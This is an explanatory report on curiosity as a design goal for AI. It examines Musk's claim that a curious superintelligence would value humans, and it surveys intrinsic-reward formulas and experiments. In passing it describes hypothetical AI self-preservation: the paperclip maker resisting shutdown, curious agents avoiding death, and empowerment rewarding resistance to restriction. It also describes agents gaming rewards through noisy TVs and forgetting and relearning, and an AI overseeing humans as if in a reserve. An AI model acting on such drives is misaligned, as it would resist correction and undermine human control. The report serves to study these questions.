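# Curiosity and open-ended learning as design goals for AI, and whether such systems would value humans

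## The claim that a curious AI would be good for people

A curious AI system seeks new information even when that information serves no other task. Researchers have built simple versions for decades, mostly because a machine that explores on its own learns skills nobody thought to teach it. Some people also propose curiosity as a way to make very powerful AI safe. They argue that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would not devote itself to one trivial goal, and that it would want to keep humanity around, both as something to study and as a source of help.

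### Musk's version, 2023 to 2026

The best-known form of the claim comes from Elon Musk, who founded xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, in 2023. He described its aims that July in a live audio discussion on Twitter, quoted in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023). Musk said xAI would try to build an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI at least as smart as a human, with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe". He said the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence, an AI far beyond any human, would find humanity much more interesting than a world without it. He guessed that the other planets, the moons and the asteroids combined are less interesting than humanity.

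Musk presented this as an alternative to giving an AI moral rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes at length his two objections to such rules. The first is political. Musk said that "if you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality." People disagree about right and wrong, and a company that trains its own answers into a powerful system imposes them on everyone else. He said he was worried about the approach of OpenAI, which he had co-founded and then left. The second objection is technical and is called the Waluigi effect, after the Super Mario character who is Luigi's exact opposite. A system that has learned good conduct in detail has also learned its opposite, and on this theory a small disturbance could flip the system from one to the other.

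Curiosity seemed to offer a way around both. The AI's regard for people is supposed to follow from the fact that they are interesting, so nobody has to settle a moral dispute first. Musk said he would have paused the development of advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic and curiosity was "the best thing I can come up with".

By late 2025 Musk had expanded his one value to three. In an interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for an AI to have. He said little about beauty except that you know it when you see it. On truth, he argued that an AI that has to believe false things will reason from them to bad conclusions and may "go insane". His example was HAL, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to bring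 the astronauts to an alien monolith but also to keep them from learning what it is, and concludes that it must deliver them dead. On curiosity, he repeated his 2023 argument, using Mars, "a bunch of rocks", as the dull alternative to Earth.

In this scheme, truth-seeking is meant to keep the AI sane, and curiosity is meant to make it want humans to continue. These are separate traits, since a bookkeeper may never write down a false figure and still have no wish to know anything outside the ledger.

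Musk gave the fullest account in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. It began from a concession. Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and human intelligence to fall at some point below one percent of the total. He found it hard to imagine the one percent being in charge. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be foolish to assume that people had any way to keep control of it. What people can still do is try to give the AI the right values before that point. (The timetable has held steady. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that AI would pass all of humanity's intelligence in roughly five years, as Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported.)

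Musk wants AI to value xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe, and he tried to derive its other values from that one. He argued that understanding requires a mind that exists, is curious, and is free of delusion, since a deluded mind would only think it understood. An AI with this mission would therefore want intelligence to last, to grow, and to come in more than one kind. It would also be curious about humanity's future, as part of the universe, and would not want to destroy humanity because then it could never see how that future turns out.

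Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms, and Musk changed his argument in reply. In 2023 he had compared people with rocks, but now he compared them with robots. "Eliminating humanity, how many robots would that get you?" he asked. He thought it would be very few next to the number that would exist anyway, and they would be copies of one another. The AI would give up everything it might have learned from watching humans develop, in exchange for a tiny increase in something it already had plenty of. This version of the argument does not require humans to be the most interesting thing possible, only that keeping them takes few resources and that more of the same robot would not replace them.

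Musk hedged these claims: "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." An AI might not stick to the mission, but he claimed that a good outcome is more likely with the mission than without it.

Musk repeated this view in October 2026, when he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the first principles for a safe AI are to pursue truth as far as possible and to be curious about everything in the universe, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) ("Musk's latest interview"), a condensed Chinese translation. He argued that a curious system would treat human civilization as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a human society spreading to other planets would hold far more information than a dead universe. He also compared humans' future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Humans set the reserve's boundary and mostly leave the animals alone, and he said a superintelligence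 would probably watch humans from a similar distance.

These accounts differ on how good the outcome would be, and the reserve is one version. Musk described to Kamath an AI that would rather see "the continuation, if not the prosperity" of humanity. He also mentioned protected zones for chimpanzees to Patel, but said that Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and named Iain Banks's Culture novels as the closest thing to a good future. In those books, superintelligent machines look after people who can have more or less whatever they want.

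In December 2026 Musk told Tablet magazine that people should hold on to freedom of action, thought and speech, along with reward by merit, and find a way to instil these in AI. Another condensed Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) of 2 December, reports that he praised an idea he had heard years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, which was to have the AI maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, so long as people do not harm one another. He acknowledged that such values are far from universal. Somebody has to choose this kind of freedom as a value and build it in, because it does not follow from curiosity. In 2023, part of curiosity's appeal had been that developers would not have to make such a choice.

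### What the argument takes for granted

Developers do not type values into current AI systems. They train the systems, and a central method is reinforcement learning. The system does something, a scoring procedure gives the result a number, and the training program adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds the system may act as if it had a goal, but many different goals can earn the same score. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if trainers reward conduct that looks curious, the system may pick up any of several aims that happen to produce such conduct.

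Goals can also be divided into terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they lead to something else. Curiosity can be either. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* gives the example of a child who asks why rainbows happen. If the child has just seen one, that is probably curiosity. If the child has a science exam the next day, it probably isn't, at least for researchers such as Jamie Jirout of the University of Virginia, who reserve the word for a desire for information for its own sake. This report uses the word more broadly, and calls the first case terminal curiosity and the second instrumental curiosity. Nearly any capable agent would have some instrumental curiosity, because better information makes nearly any goal easier to reach. Musk's argument depends on terminal curiosity, because an agent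 that studies people only to get something else from them has no reason to continue once it has it.

Terminal curiosity is a form of intrinsic motivation, a drive to act for something the activity itself yields, such as novelty or learning, without needing an outside reward. Animals seem to have it too. The neuroscientist Benjamin Hayden and colleagues gave monkeys water as a treat and let them find out in advance whether it was coming. According to Scientific American, the monkeys chose to find out 80 to 90 percent of the time and would even give up larger rewards to know. Engineers have several rival formulas for building such a drive into a machine, and an AI's behaviour depends heavily on which one they pick.

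People often mention openness in the same breath as curiosity, and the word covers three things that can come apart:

- readiness to take in new experience, as in a traveller who will try any food;
- readiness to take in new evidence, as in a scientist who drops a theory when the data go against it;
- readiness to take on new goals, as in someone who starts a career over at fifty.

A malaria researcher might explore widely and be willing to revise any belief about the world, yet never waver in wanting to cure malaria. An AI could likewise do both without any change in its goals.

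Supporters of curiosity want to avoid a narrow goal, meaning a simple aim that an agent pursues without limit and at the expense of everything else. The standard example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, is a superintelligent AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will toward people, but making more paperclips always serves its aim, and farmland, cities and human bodies all contain matter that it could use.

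In the study of AI risk, the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so cleverness alone would not make the machine see paperclips as pointless and give up on them. A second idea from the field, instrumental convergence, is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The paperclip maker, for example, would resist being switched off because it could not make paperclips while off. Musk's observation that you cannot understand the universe if you do not exist applies the same reasoning to a curious machine.

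### The argument in five premises

Musk has never set out the case as a formal argument, and other people who favour curious or open-ended AI emphasise different parts of it, but it can be summarised as five claims. In the main argument, curiosity keeps the AI's aims broad, the AI takes an interest in humans, and that interest leads it to treat them well. All three claims must be true for this argument to work. A separate argument is that humans would be useful to the AI, whether or not it found them interesting. Both arguments also require that developers can build the kind of curiosity they have in mind.

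1. **A curious or open AI would not fix on a narrow goal.** Musk mostly assumes this. It is built into the choice of mission, since "the universe" leaves nothing out, and he told Patel that an AI with this mission has to be curious about everything in it. The premise concerns what the AI wants, and evidence that it explores a lot or learns fast does not settle that. Either the AI must be open to new goals, or its one goal, knowledge, must be of a sort that leaves room for other things.

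2. **It would find humans more worth studying than anything it could make in their place.** Rocks are the easy comparison. The harder one takes the land, energy and matter that people use and asks what else a superintelligence could do with them, whether that is a million varieties of robot, a simulation, or some form of life that nobody has thought of. Musk's point about small gains and lost information belongs here. So does the question of how long the interest would last, because a subject can run out.

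3. **It would keep what it studies alive, free and well.** These are three conditions, and each can fail while the others hold. An animal in a good zoo is alive and well and not free. Musk's own pictures of the future differ on exactly this point, from the watched reserve to the plenty of the Culture novels. The premise says that an interest in humans brings with it a wish to see them flourish, or at least a reason to leave them alone.

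4. **It would have a use for what humans contribute.** Contributions here means data, ideas, judgements, feedback and choices of what matters. People count on this route as colleagues or suppliers, and someone who is dull to study could still be worth having around. Musk has said things that point this way. He told Kamath that the hard part of understanding the universe is knowing what to ask, and that a larger human population would be likelier to get there than a smaller one. In December 2026, by Huxiu's account, he said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, and that hardy, adaptable humans should remain as its last line of safety. He has also said the opposite, or close to it. The October interview in Huxiu has him predicting that AI and robots will beat individual humans at every task, in the quality of their decisions as well as in efficiency.

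5. **Developers can produce the curiosity they intend.** The word "curious" in a mission statement does nothing by itself. Somebody has to turn it into data and rewards, and the system that comes out of training has to want what the developers meant, including in situations that training never covered. Musk's answer to Patel had two parts. Future systems will train against physical reality, which no one can fool, since a rocket with a design error blows up. And engineers will build what he called debuggers for the mind of an AI, tools that trace a mistake or an attempt to deceive back to the stage of training it came from, down to the single artificial neuron if need be. Musk said xAI was working on such tools, and that Anthropic had done a good job of looking inside its models. In the meantime Grok, which xAI trains under this mission, gives outsiders something to check the premise against.

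## How curiosity is defined and rewarded in learning machines

To train a curious machine, a developer has to write a rule that scores every experience. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) found no widely accepted definition of curiosity even in people and animals, so developers have no standard rule to copy.

Most of the rules that engineers use began as answers to a practical problem. Reinforcement learning has nothing to work with until the agent stumbles on a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about collecting keys and dodging traps in a series of chambers, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. The usual remedy is a bonus, which makes the total reward

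r = e + i

where e comes from the task, such as points in a game, and i is extra reward for exploring. For an engineer, a definition of curiosity is a formula for i.

### Counts and surprise

The simplest formula pays the agent for going where it has seldom been:

i = 1/√N(s)

An agent can be given a bonus of 1/√N(s) for reaching a state s, where a state is one complete situation, such as a position on a board, and N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited it. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, a half on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth, so the agent keeps moving on to rarer states. This works on a small board, but on a video screen almost no state occurs twice, so the bonus is nearly the same everywhere and doesn't guide the agent.

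Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to count where nothing repeats exactly. Their agent has a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Call it ρ just before the agent sees the screen and ρ′ just after. If the model worked like an ordinary tally, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), for some N visits out of n. Solving for N gives what they called a pseudo-count:

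N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting raises the probability from 1 percent to 2 percent, N is about 1, as though the agent had seen the screen once before. If the probability rises only to 1.01 percent, N is about 99. Later methods give the agent a bonus proportional to one over the square root of N, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes.

Counting measures how unfamiliar something is, which is different from how unexpected it is. Modirshanechi and colleagues illustrate this with two streams of letters. One repeats AAAB, and the other is random, with A appearing three quarters of the time. B is rarer than A in both. An observer who knows the pattern can predict every B in the repeating stream, but in the random stream B is always more surprising than A.

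A bonus for the unexpected uses prediction error. The agent predicts what will follow from its action, and the reward grows with the gap between prediction and outcome:

i = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave it. With logarithms to base 2, an event the agent gave a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event it gave a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. An agent rewarded for surprisal goes where its predictions are bad, which is often where it has most to learn.

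Predicting every pixel of the next image is a poor basis for curiosity. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent could never predict where each leaf would be, so it would stay curious about the leaves for ever, even though they made no difference to anything it did. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to care only about what it can control and what can affect it, such as an approaching car.

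Their curiosity module does this with two neural networks. One looks at the situation before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. To guess well, it has to boil each image down to features that bear on the agent's actions, and it has no reason to keep the leaves. The other network predicts the next set of features, and its error is the reward:

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ stands for the actual features of the next situation, φ̂ for the predicted ones, and η for a number that sets the size of the bonus. Leaves drop out this way, but randomness that the agent itself sets off does not, and that turned out to be a serious hole.

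### The coin and the noisy television

Each outcome of a fair coin flip has a probability of one half, so every flip carries 1 bit of surprise, from the first to the thousandth. An agent that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing about it from these flips, but if the agent is rewarded for prediction error, it would keep flipping the coin forever.

The noisy TV problem is named after a television showing static, which acts like many such coins flipped at once. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates the problem to 1991, right after the first agents with prediction-error rewards. More training does not solve it. Even with a perfect model of the world, an agent's average reward equals the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of what comes next, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random.

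Information gain avoids this by measuring how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about how the world works. Then

i = Σ p_after(θ) log₂ [ p_after(θ) / p_before(θ) ]

with the sum running over all the hypotheses. (The expression is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If the observation leaves every probability where it was, the gain is zero, which is what the fair coin yields on each flip.

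Now suppose you don't know a coin's bias, and every bias from always-tails to always-heads is equally likely. Before the first flip, you are 1 bit uncertain about the outcome. If you knew the bias, you would still be uncertain by 0.72 bits on average across the possible biases. The difference, about 0.28 bits, is how much you can expect the flip to teach you about the bias. If the coin lands heads, your estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip rises from a half to two thirds.

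Later flips provide less information about the coin. After ten flips with five heads, the expected information gain from the next flip is about 0.06 bits. After a hundred flips with fifty heads, it is about 0.007 bits, although the surprise is one bit in both cases. The first hundred flips of an unknown coin provide less than 3 bits of expected information gain in total, compared with 100 bits of surprise from a hundred flips of a fair coin.

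So under information gain, an agent loses interest in any fixed source as it learns about it. This matters for the claim that a curious AI would keep finding people interesting. A coin whose bias kept drifting would continue to provide a small reward, because old flips would become poor evidence of its current bias. In Musk's picture of an AI that watches humanity develop, people are a changing source of this kind.

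Nobody can list every hypothesis a large neural network might represent, so engineers approximate information gain. A common method is to train several networks on the same experience and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. With enough data, the networks should all predict a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and the agent would no longer be rewarded for watching it flip. Information gain also doesn't depend on subject matter, so a bit of information about a coin earns the same reward as a bit about malaria.

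### Schmidhuber's learning progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on machine curiosity since 1990. His first version rewarded prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would improve. In 1991 he switched to rewarding the improvement itself, and by 1995 he had a version based on information gain.

The general theory, which Schmidhuber (2008) set out in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats understanding as compression. Someone who knows the law of gravity can record a thousand falling apples in far fewer symbols than someone who must write down every position. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. When it finds one, the reward is the number of bits saved:

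i = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the length of the encoding. Both compressors have to encode the same history, because otherwise the agent could seem to improve just by moving on to easier data.

Schmidhuber defined interestingness in terms of compression. He called a thing beautiful to an observer who can encode it briefly, and interesting while the encoding is still getting shorter, so interestingness is the rate of change of beauty. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and white noise is boring because it can't be compressed. Similarly, you tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, and one in a wholly unfamiliar style may never interest you. In *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010), he called the predictor's learning progress the "fun" of the part of the system that chooses actions.

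Under this definition, how interesting something is depends on the observer. The digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner, yet a very short program produces all of them. A machine that is better than us at finding patterns may have little to learn from what fascinates us, or much to learn from what we take for noise. It will also drop a subject it could still compress if another offers more progress for the same effort. For Musk's argument to work, the machine must therefore still have something to learn about people, and studying them must compete with everything else it could study.

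Some evidence suggests that people work this way. The Scientific American article cited earlier describes a 2021 experiment by the developmental roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, the neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb and others, in which nearly 400 people chose among four online games. In each game, they had to find out which monsters liked which foods. Three games had rules, each harder than the last, and the fourth was random. The players decided what to play next based on both how often they were right and how fast they were improving.

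Oudeyer's group had built a robot on the same principle. Torso, which has two arms and sits at a table with joysticks, looks for goals on which it is making progress. Scientific American reports that in 15 to 20 hours it learned to steer a second robot with a joystick, use that robot to push a ball around, and change the colour of the lights. When Torso was rewarded only for prediction error, its own movements distracted it.

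Learning progress has been hard to use as a reward at scale. To measure it, a system must repeatedly test its earlier and current versions on the same data, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do that for their agents. If the reward counts gains and ignores losses, an agent can also exploit it by forgetting something and relearning it to earn the reward again.

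Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, proved that a particular version resists this. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) The agent's model takes a test on a fixed set of examples that the agent cannot see or change. Its reward at each step is the old test error minus the new one, and it goes negative when the model gets worse. Over many steps the middle terms cancel:

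(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_T₋₁ − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

The total reward equals the improvement from start to finish, so forgetting and relearning can't add to it. A finite test only estimates true performance, and in experiments the gap shrank roughly as the inverse square root of the number of test examples (the measured exponent was −0.527). The reward also held up against a noisy TV. However, when a test was carelessly reused, an attacker who saw only the scores could learn to game it. Rounding the scores or drawing fresh samples limited the attack.

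The cancelling sum also limits how much more reward an agent of this type can earn on any fixed test, because its errors cannot fall below the noise in the data. Eventually the agent has nothing left to gain from that test.

### A random target, and a reward for control

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues looked for a method that takes less computation than measuring progress. They listed four reasons a prediction can be wrong, of which only the first indicates that an experience is new: the agent has seen few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training has failed to find a good model even though one exists.

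Their method gives the agent an artificial question to answer about each screen. One neural network, the target, has random settings that never change. It turns any screen x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing. A second network tries to predict the list, and the reward is its error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor's error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error indicates novelty. The target, f(x), is always the same for a given screen, and the predictor has the capacity to learn it. Coin flips should therefore stop producing reward once the agent has seen both faces often enough. Static is harder to learn because each frame is a new picture. Predicting f(x) doesn't require knowing how the world works, so an agent can earn the full reward without understanding any of the game's rules.

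Empowerment rewards something else again, the agent's influence over its own future observations. The usual definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action in state s, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and I is their mutual information, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. In a room with four open doors to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits, because the choice of door settles which of four outcomes follows. Lock the doors and it falls to zero. A remote control that brings up a random channel is worth nothing, while one with a working button for each of eight channels is worth 3 bits.

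That solves the noisy-TV problem, but empowerment doesn't specifically reward learning. Once the agent has found the place with the most options, it can stay there, because the reward doesn't fade with familiarity as the others do. Earlier work on empowerment also assumed that the agent already knew exactly what its actions would do. Of all these measures, empowerment comes closest to the instrumental goals that worry people who study AI risk, because anyone who restricts the agent's options, for example by locking a door, lowers its reward.

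### What curious agents did in games

The best-known experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and used agents that were tiny by current standards. Pathak and colleagues put an agent in a nine-room maze from the shooter game Doom, with a single reward for reaching a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away by the best route, it never learned to find the vest with ordinary reinforcement learning. With the curiosity module, it learned to succeed every time. A rival method that rewarded an approximation of information gain averaged 46 percent, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the difference may not be due to the reward alone. From 350 steps away, the agent with the curiosity module still reached a perfect score in two thirds of the runs.

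In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the same team removed all of the game's rewards. The agent still got through more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. An agent trained only on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, but after further curiosity training there, its average fell to 98. It had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and everything before the obstacle was familiar, so it received almost no curiosity reward and its skills decayed. Pathak and colleagues compared this to boredom.

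A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity alone on a larger scale in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They ran agents with prediction-error rewards in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended, yet the best version outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. Random play is a low standard, but some agents far exceeded it. One discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both sides of a Pong game, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running it.

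These agents learned to stay alive without any explicit reward for survival. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, so it earned them little curiosity reward. Their behavior is a concrete example of both Musk's remark that you have to exist in order to understand the universe and the worry about instrumental convergence.

Burda and colleagues suggested that curious agents scored points in video games because designers lay out levels so that seeking new things leads to progress. In games that lacked this structure, perhaps including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Curiosity would also lack this advantage in environments that nobody designed for exploration.

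The experiments with random network distillation used six games with very rare rewards, and here the agents received the game's points as well as the bonus. The final average scores, after nearly two billion frames of play in most of the experiments, were:

| Game | Random network distillation | Prediction error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
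| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The score in Montezuma's Revenge drew attention in the field because it was the first above the human average by a method that used neither human demonstrations nor access to the game's internal memory. One run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and finished it, scoring 17,500 points. An agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's points, found up to 21 rooms. Results in the other games were mixed. The bonus made no real difference in Solaris, and no method found any rewards in Pitfall! Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rarely learned to save its keys for the last two doors, because the bonus for doing so was too small and came too late.

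Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a rolling skull or slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggested that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, so the novelty bonus stays high. The bonus rewards rare experiences whether or not they are worthwhile or safe.

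The prediction-error agent scored 400 points, far below the score with no bonus, because of an unintended noisy TV. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through. It moved back and forth between the two rooms indefinitely because that unpredictability kept earning it the bonus.

Other tests deliberately included the television. Pathak and colleagues covered 40 percent of their agent's view with white noise, and the curiosity module still got a perfect score because the noise had nothing to do with the agent's actions. The large-scale study then put a TV in a maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. The picture now depended on an action, and learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually found the goal. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries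 the TV with it and can watch at any time. Under random network distillation, which was supposed to solve this problem, the TV was the most rewarding thing in the maze. A version with an added memory, which gives smaller rewards for kinds of surprise it has met before, scored 0.9 and was the only curious agent in the test to beat the agent without curiosity, which scored 0.85.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

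A language model learning to solve mathematics problems is in much the same position as the player of Montezuma's Revenge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a program checks the final answer and nothing rewards the steps along the way. Models trained this way also tend to settle early on a few methods, after which progress can stall or reverse.

*CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, adds a bonus for surprising answers, meaning those made up of words to which the model had given low probability. Without a limit, this bonus would reward gibberish, so the method caps it at a fraction of the ordinary reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the cap is a third, then an unusual correct answer can earn up to 1.33 points, while an unusual wrong answer still earns nothing. The bonus carries the most weight early in training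 and shrinks later. A second signal is the disagreement among several separate estimates of how much reward an answer will bring. When the estimates disagree, the model is probably dealing with something unfamiliar. Engineers use the same method to approximate information gain.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) trains a model without an answer key. Its method generates many lines of reasoning for each problem and rewards the model according to how consistent they are. Comparing lines that all look alike provides little information, so a curiosity reward favours reasoning steps to which the model assigned a low probability. A penalty stops a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the score.

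*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. Entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if two words are equally likely. Training gives extra weight to choices the model made while uncertain, without pushing it to be uncertain more often. The gains held up when the model had many attempts at each problem, which suggests it could now reach solutions it had missed before.

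All three methods measure the model's surprise at its own words. When an agent in a maze makes a bad prediction, it learns something about the maze, but a model that writes an unlikely sentence learns nothing about the world until the checker marks the result. Developers use the bonus to get more correct answers, and *CDE* reduces it as training goes on. The curiosity is therefore an instrumental part of the training method, and nothing in these papers suggests that the finished model wants to find things out.

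*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) comes a little closer to the everyday meaning of curiosity. When an agent that operates a phone is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, it looks up outside information and writes itself a reference card. The agent is seeking information about the world, though again to do what the user asked.

### No best measure, and the difference between information and knowledge

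Researchers have rarely compared these formulas under equal conditions, as Ady (2023) complains in *Specific Machine Curiosity*. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) did so by simulating agents in many small artificial worlds that varied in randomness and patterns of connection. They tested six rewards: novelty (a form of counting), surprise, information gain, a simple form of empowerment, and two newer measures that favour varied behaviour and hard-to-reach places. They scored each agent on how many states it found, how accurate its model of the world became, and how evenly it kept visiting those states.

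Information gain was usually best for finding states and for accuracy, and novelty was best for even coverage, but the ranking changed a lot with the type of world. An agent that combined the two came close to the best on all three measures in every type, and it also did very well at collecting ordinary rewards. The combination makes sense because information gain stops rewarding the agent for visiting a place once it has understood it, and novelty rewards it for going back to check. These worlds were small, with few states, and it is an open question whether the result carries over to anything like the real world.

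Ady also points to features of human curiosity that the usual formulas leave out, including that it stops when satisfied. Someone curious about how a detective novel ends stops wondering after reading the last chapter, whereas a standard curiosity bonus keeps rewarding an agent for finding unfamiliar things. Ady built a small prototype agent with this property and two others. If an AI's curiosity about people worked this way, it might get answers to its questions about them and stop being curious.

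The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) argues in *Knowledge and surprise* that curiosity aims at knowledge, and that knowledge is more than stored information because you can only know what is true. One of her examples is Schmidhuber's screen of white noise, which is as rich in information as a signal can be but offers nothing to know. On her account, surprise still drives learning, because creatures like us learn by correcting mistaken predictions, and seeking surprise leads us to keep correcting them. She also notes that a machine can acquire knowledge without any curiosity. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, learned from a reward for winning.

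Not all the formulas for i reflect this distinction. Suppose that a coin is fair, that you don't know it, and that the first five flips all come up heads. Your estimate of the chance of heads on the next flip moves from one half, which was right, to six in seven. The information gain, which compares your beliefs before and after, is about 1.4 bits, so the formula rewards you even though your estimate got worse. With enough further flips, the error would disappear. Mittal and Gupta's sealed test, applied to other flips of the same coin, would score the same change in belief at about minus half a bit per flip. Musk names truth and curiosity as separate values for an AI. With most of these formulas they would have to be separate, because the curiosity reward alone does not depend on whether the machine's new beliefs are true.

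## Agents that want nothing but knowledge

The agents in those experiments were small, and much of their behavior reflects the limits of their networks and their games. To find out where curiosity leads when ability is no obstacle, theorists imagine an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to understand its universe, and work out mathematically what it would do. This "knowledge-seeking agent" is the purest form of the AI that Musk describes.

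### AIXI without the reward

The theory starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of maximal intelligence. AIXI begins with every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each one a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a K of 10 therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a K of 20. After each observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted it. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, treats agents of this kind as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

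Somebody outside AIXI has to supply its reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no external reward because its only goal is to explore its world completely. It forms beliefs and plans as AIXI does, and differs only in its utility function, the rule that scores what happens.

There are two main versions of that rule. Both use the agent's overall forecast of an observation e, which is

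ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

where w(ν) is the current weight of world ν and ν(e) is the probability of e in that world. An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, which shows up in the weights w, or because the world itself is random, which shows up in ν. The entropy-seeking agent gets credit for both:

u = −log₂ ξ(e)

The information-seeking agent gets credit only for narrowing down the worlds:

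u = H(w before e) − H(w after e)

Here H(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. (For a single observation this can differ from the formula for information gain in the previous section, but the two have the same expected value.)

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one lights a lamp that is either always red or always green, and the agent thinks each equally likely. The agent knows that the right one shows one of eight colours at random. An entropy-seeker expects 1 bit from the left button and 3 bits from the right, so it keeps pressing the right button forever. An information-seeker expects 1 bit from the left button and nothing from the right, so it presses the left button once and then has no reason to press either again. In a world without randomness, the two agents have much the same interests, because all their uncertainty about what they will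 see comes from what they don't yet know about the world.

### Tests in a grid world

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) built simplified versions of these agents and put them in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent could sense only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. A dispenser hidden in the maze looked like any empty tile but gave 100 points three times in four. The agents planned six steps ahead, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

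In one test, the maze also had a tile that produced random observations. The entropy-seekers settled there and stopped exploring, as expected from the noisy TV problem, while the information-seeker explored normally.

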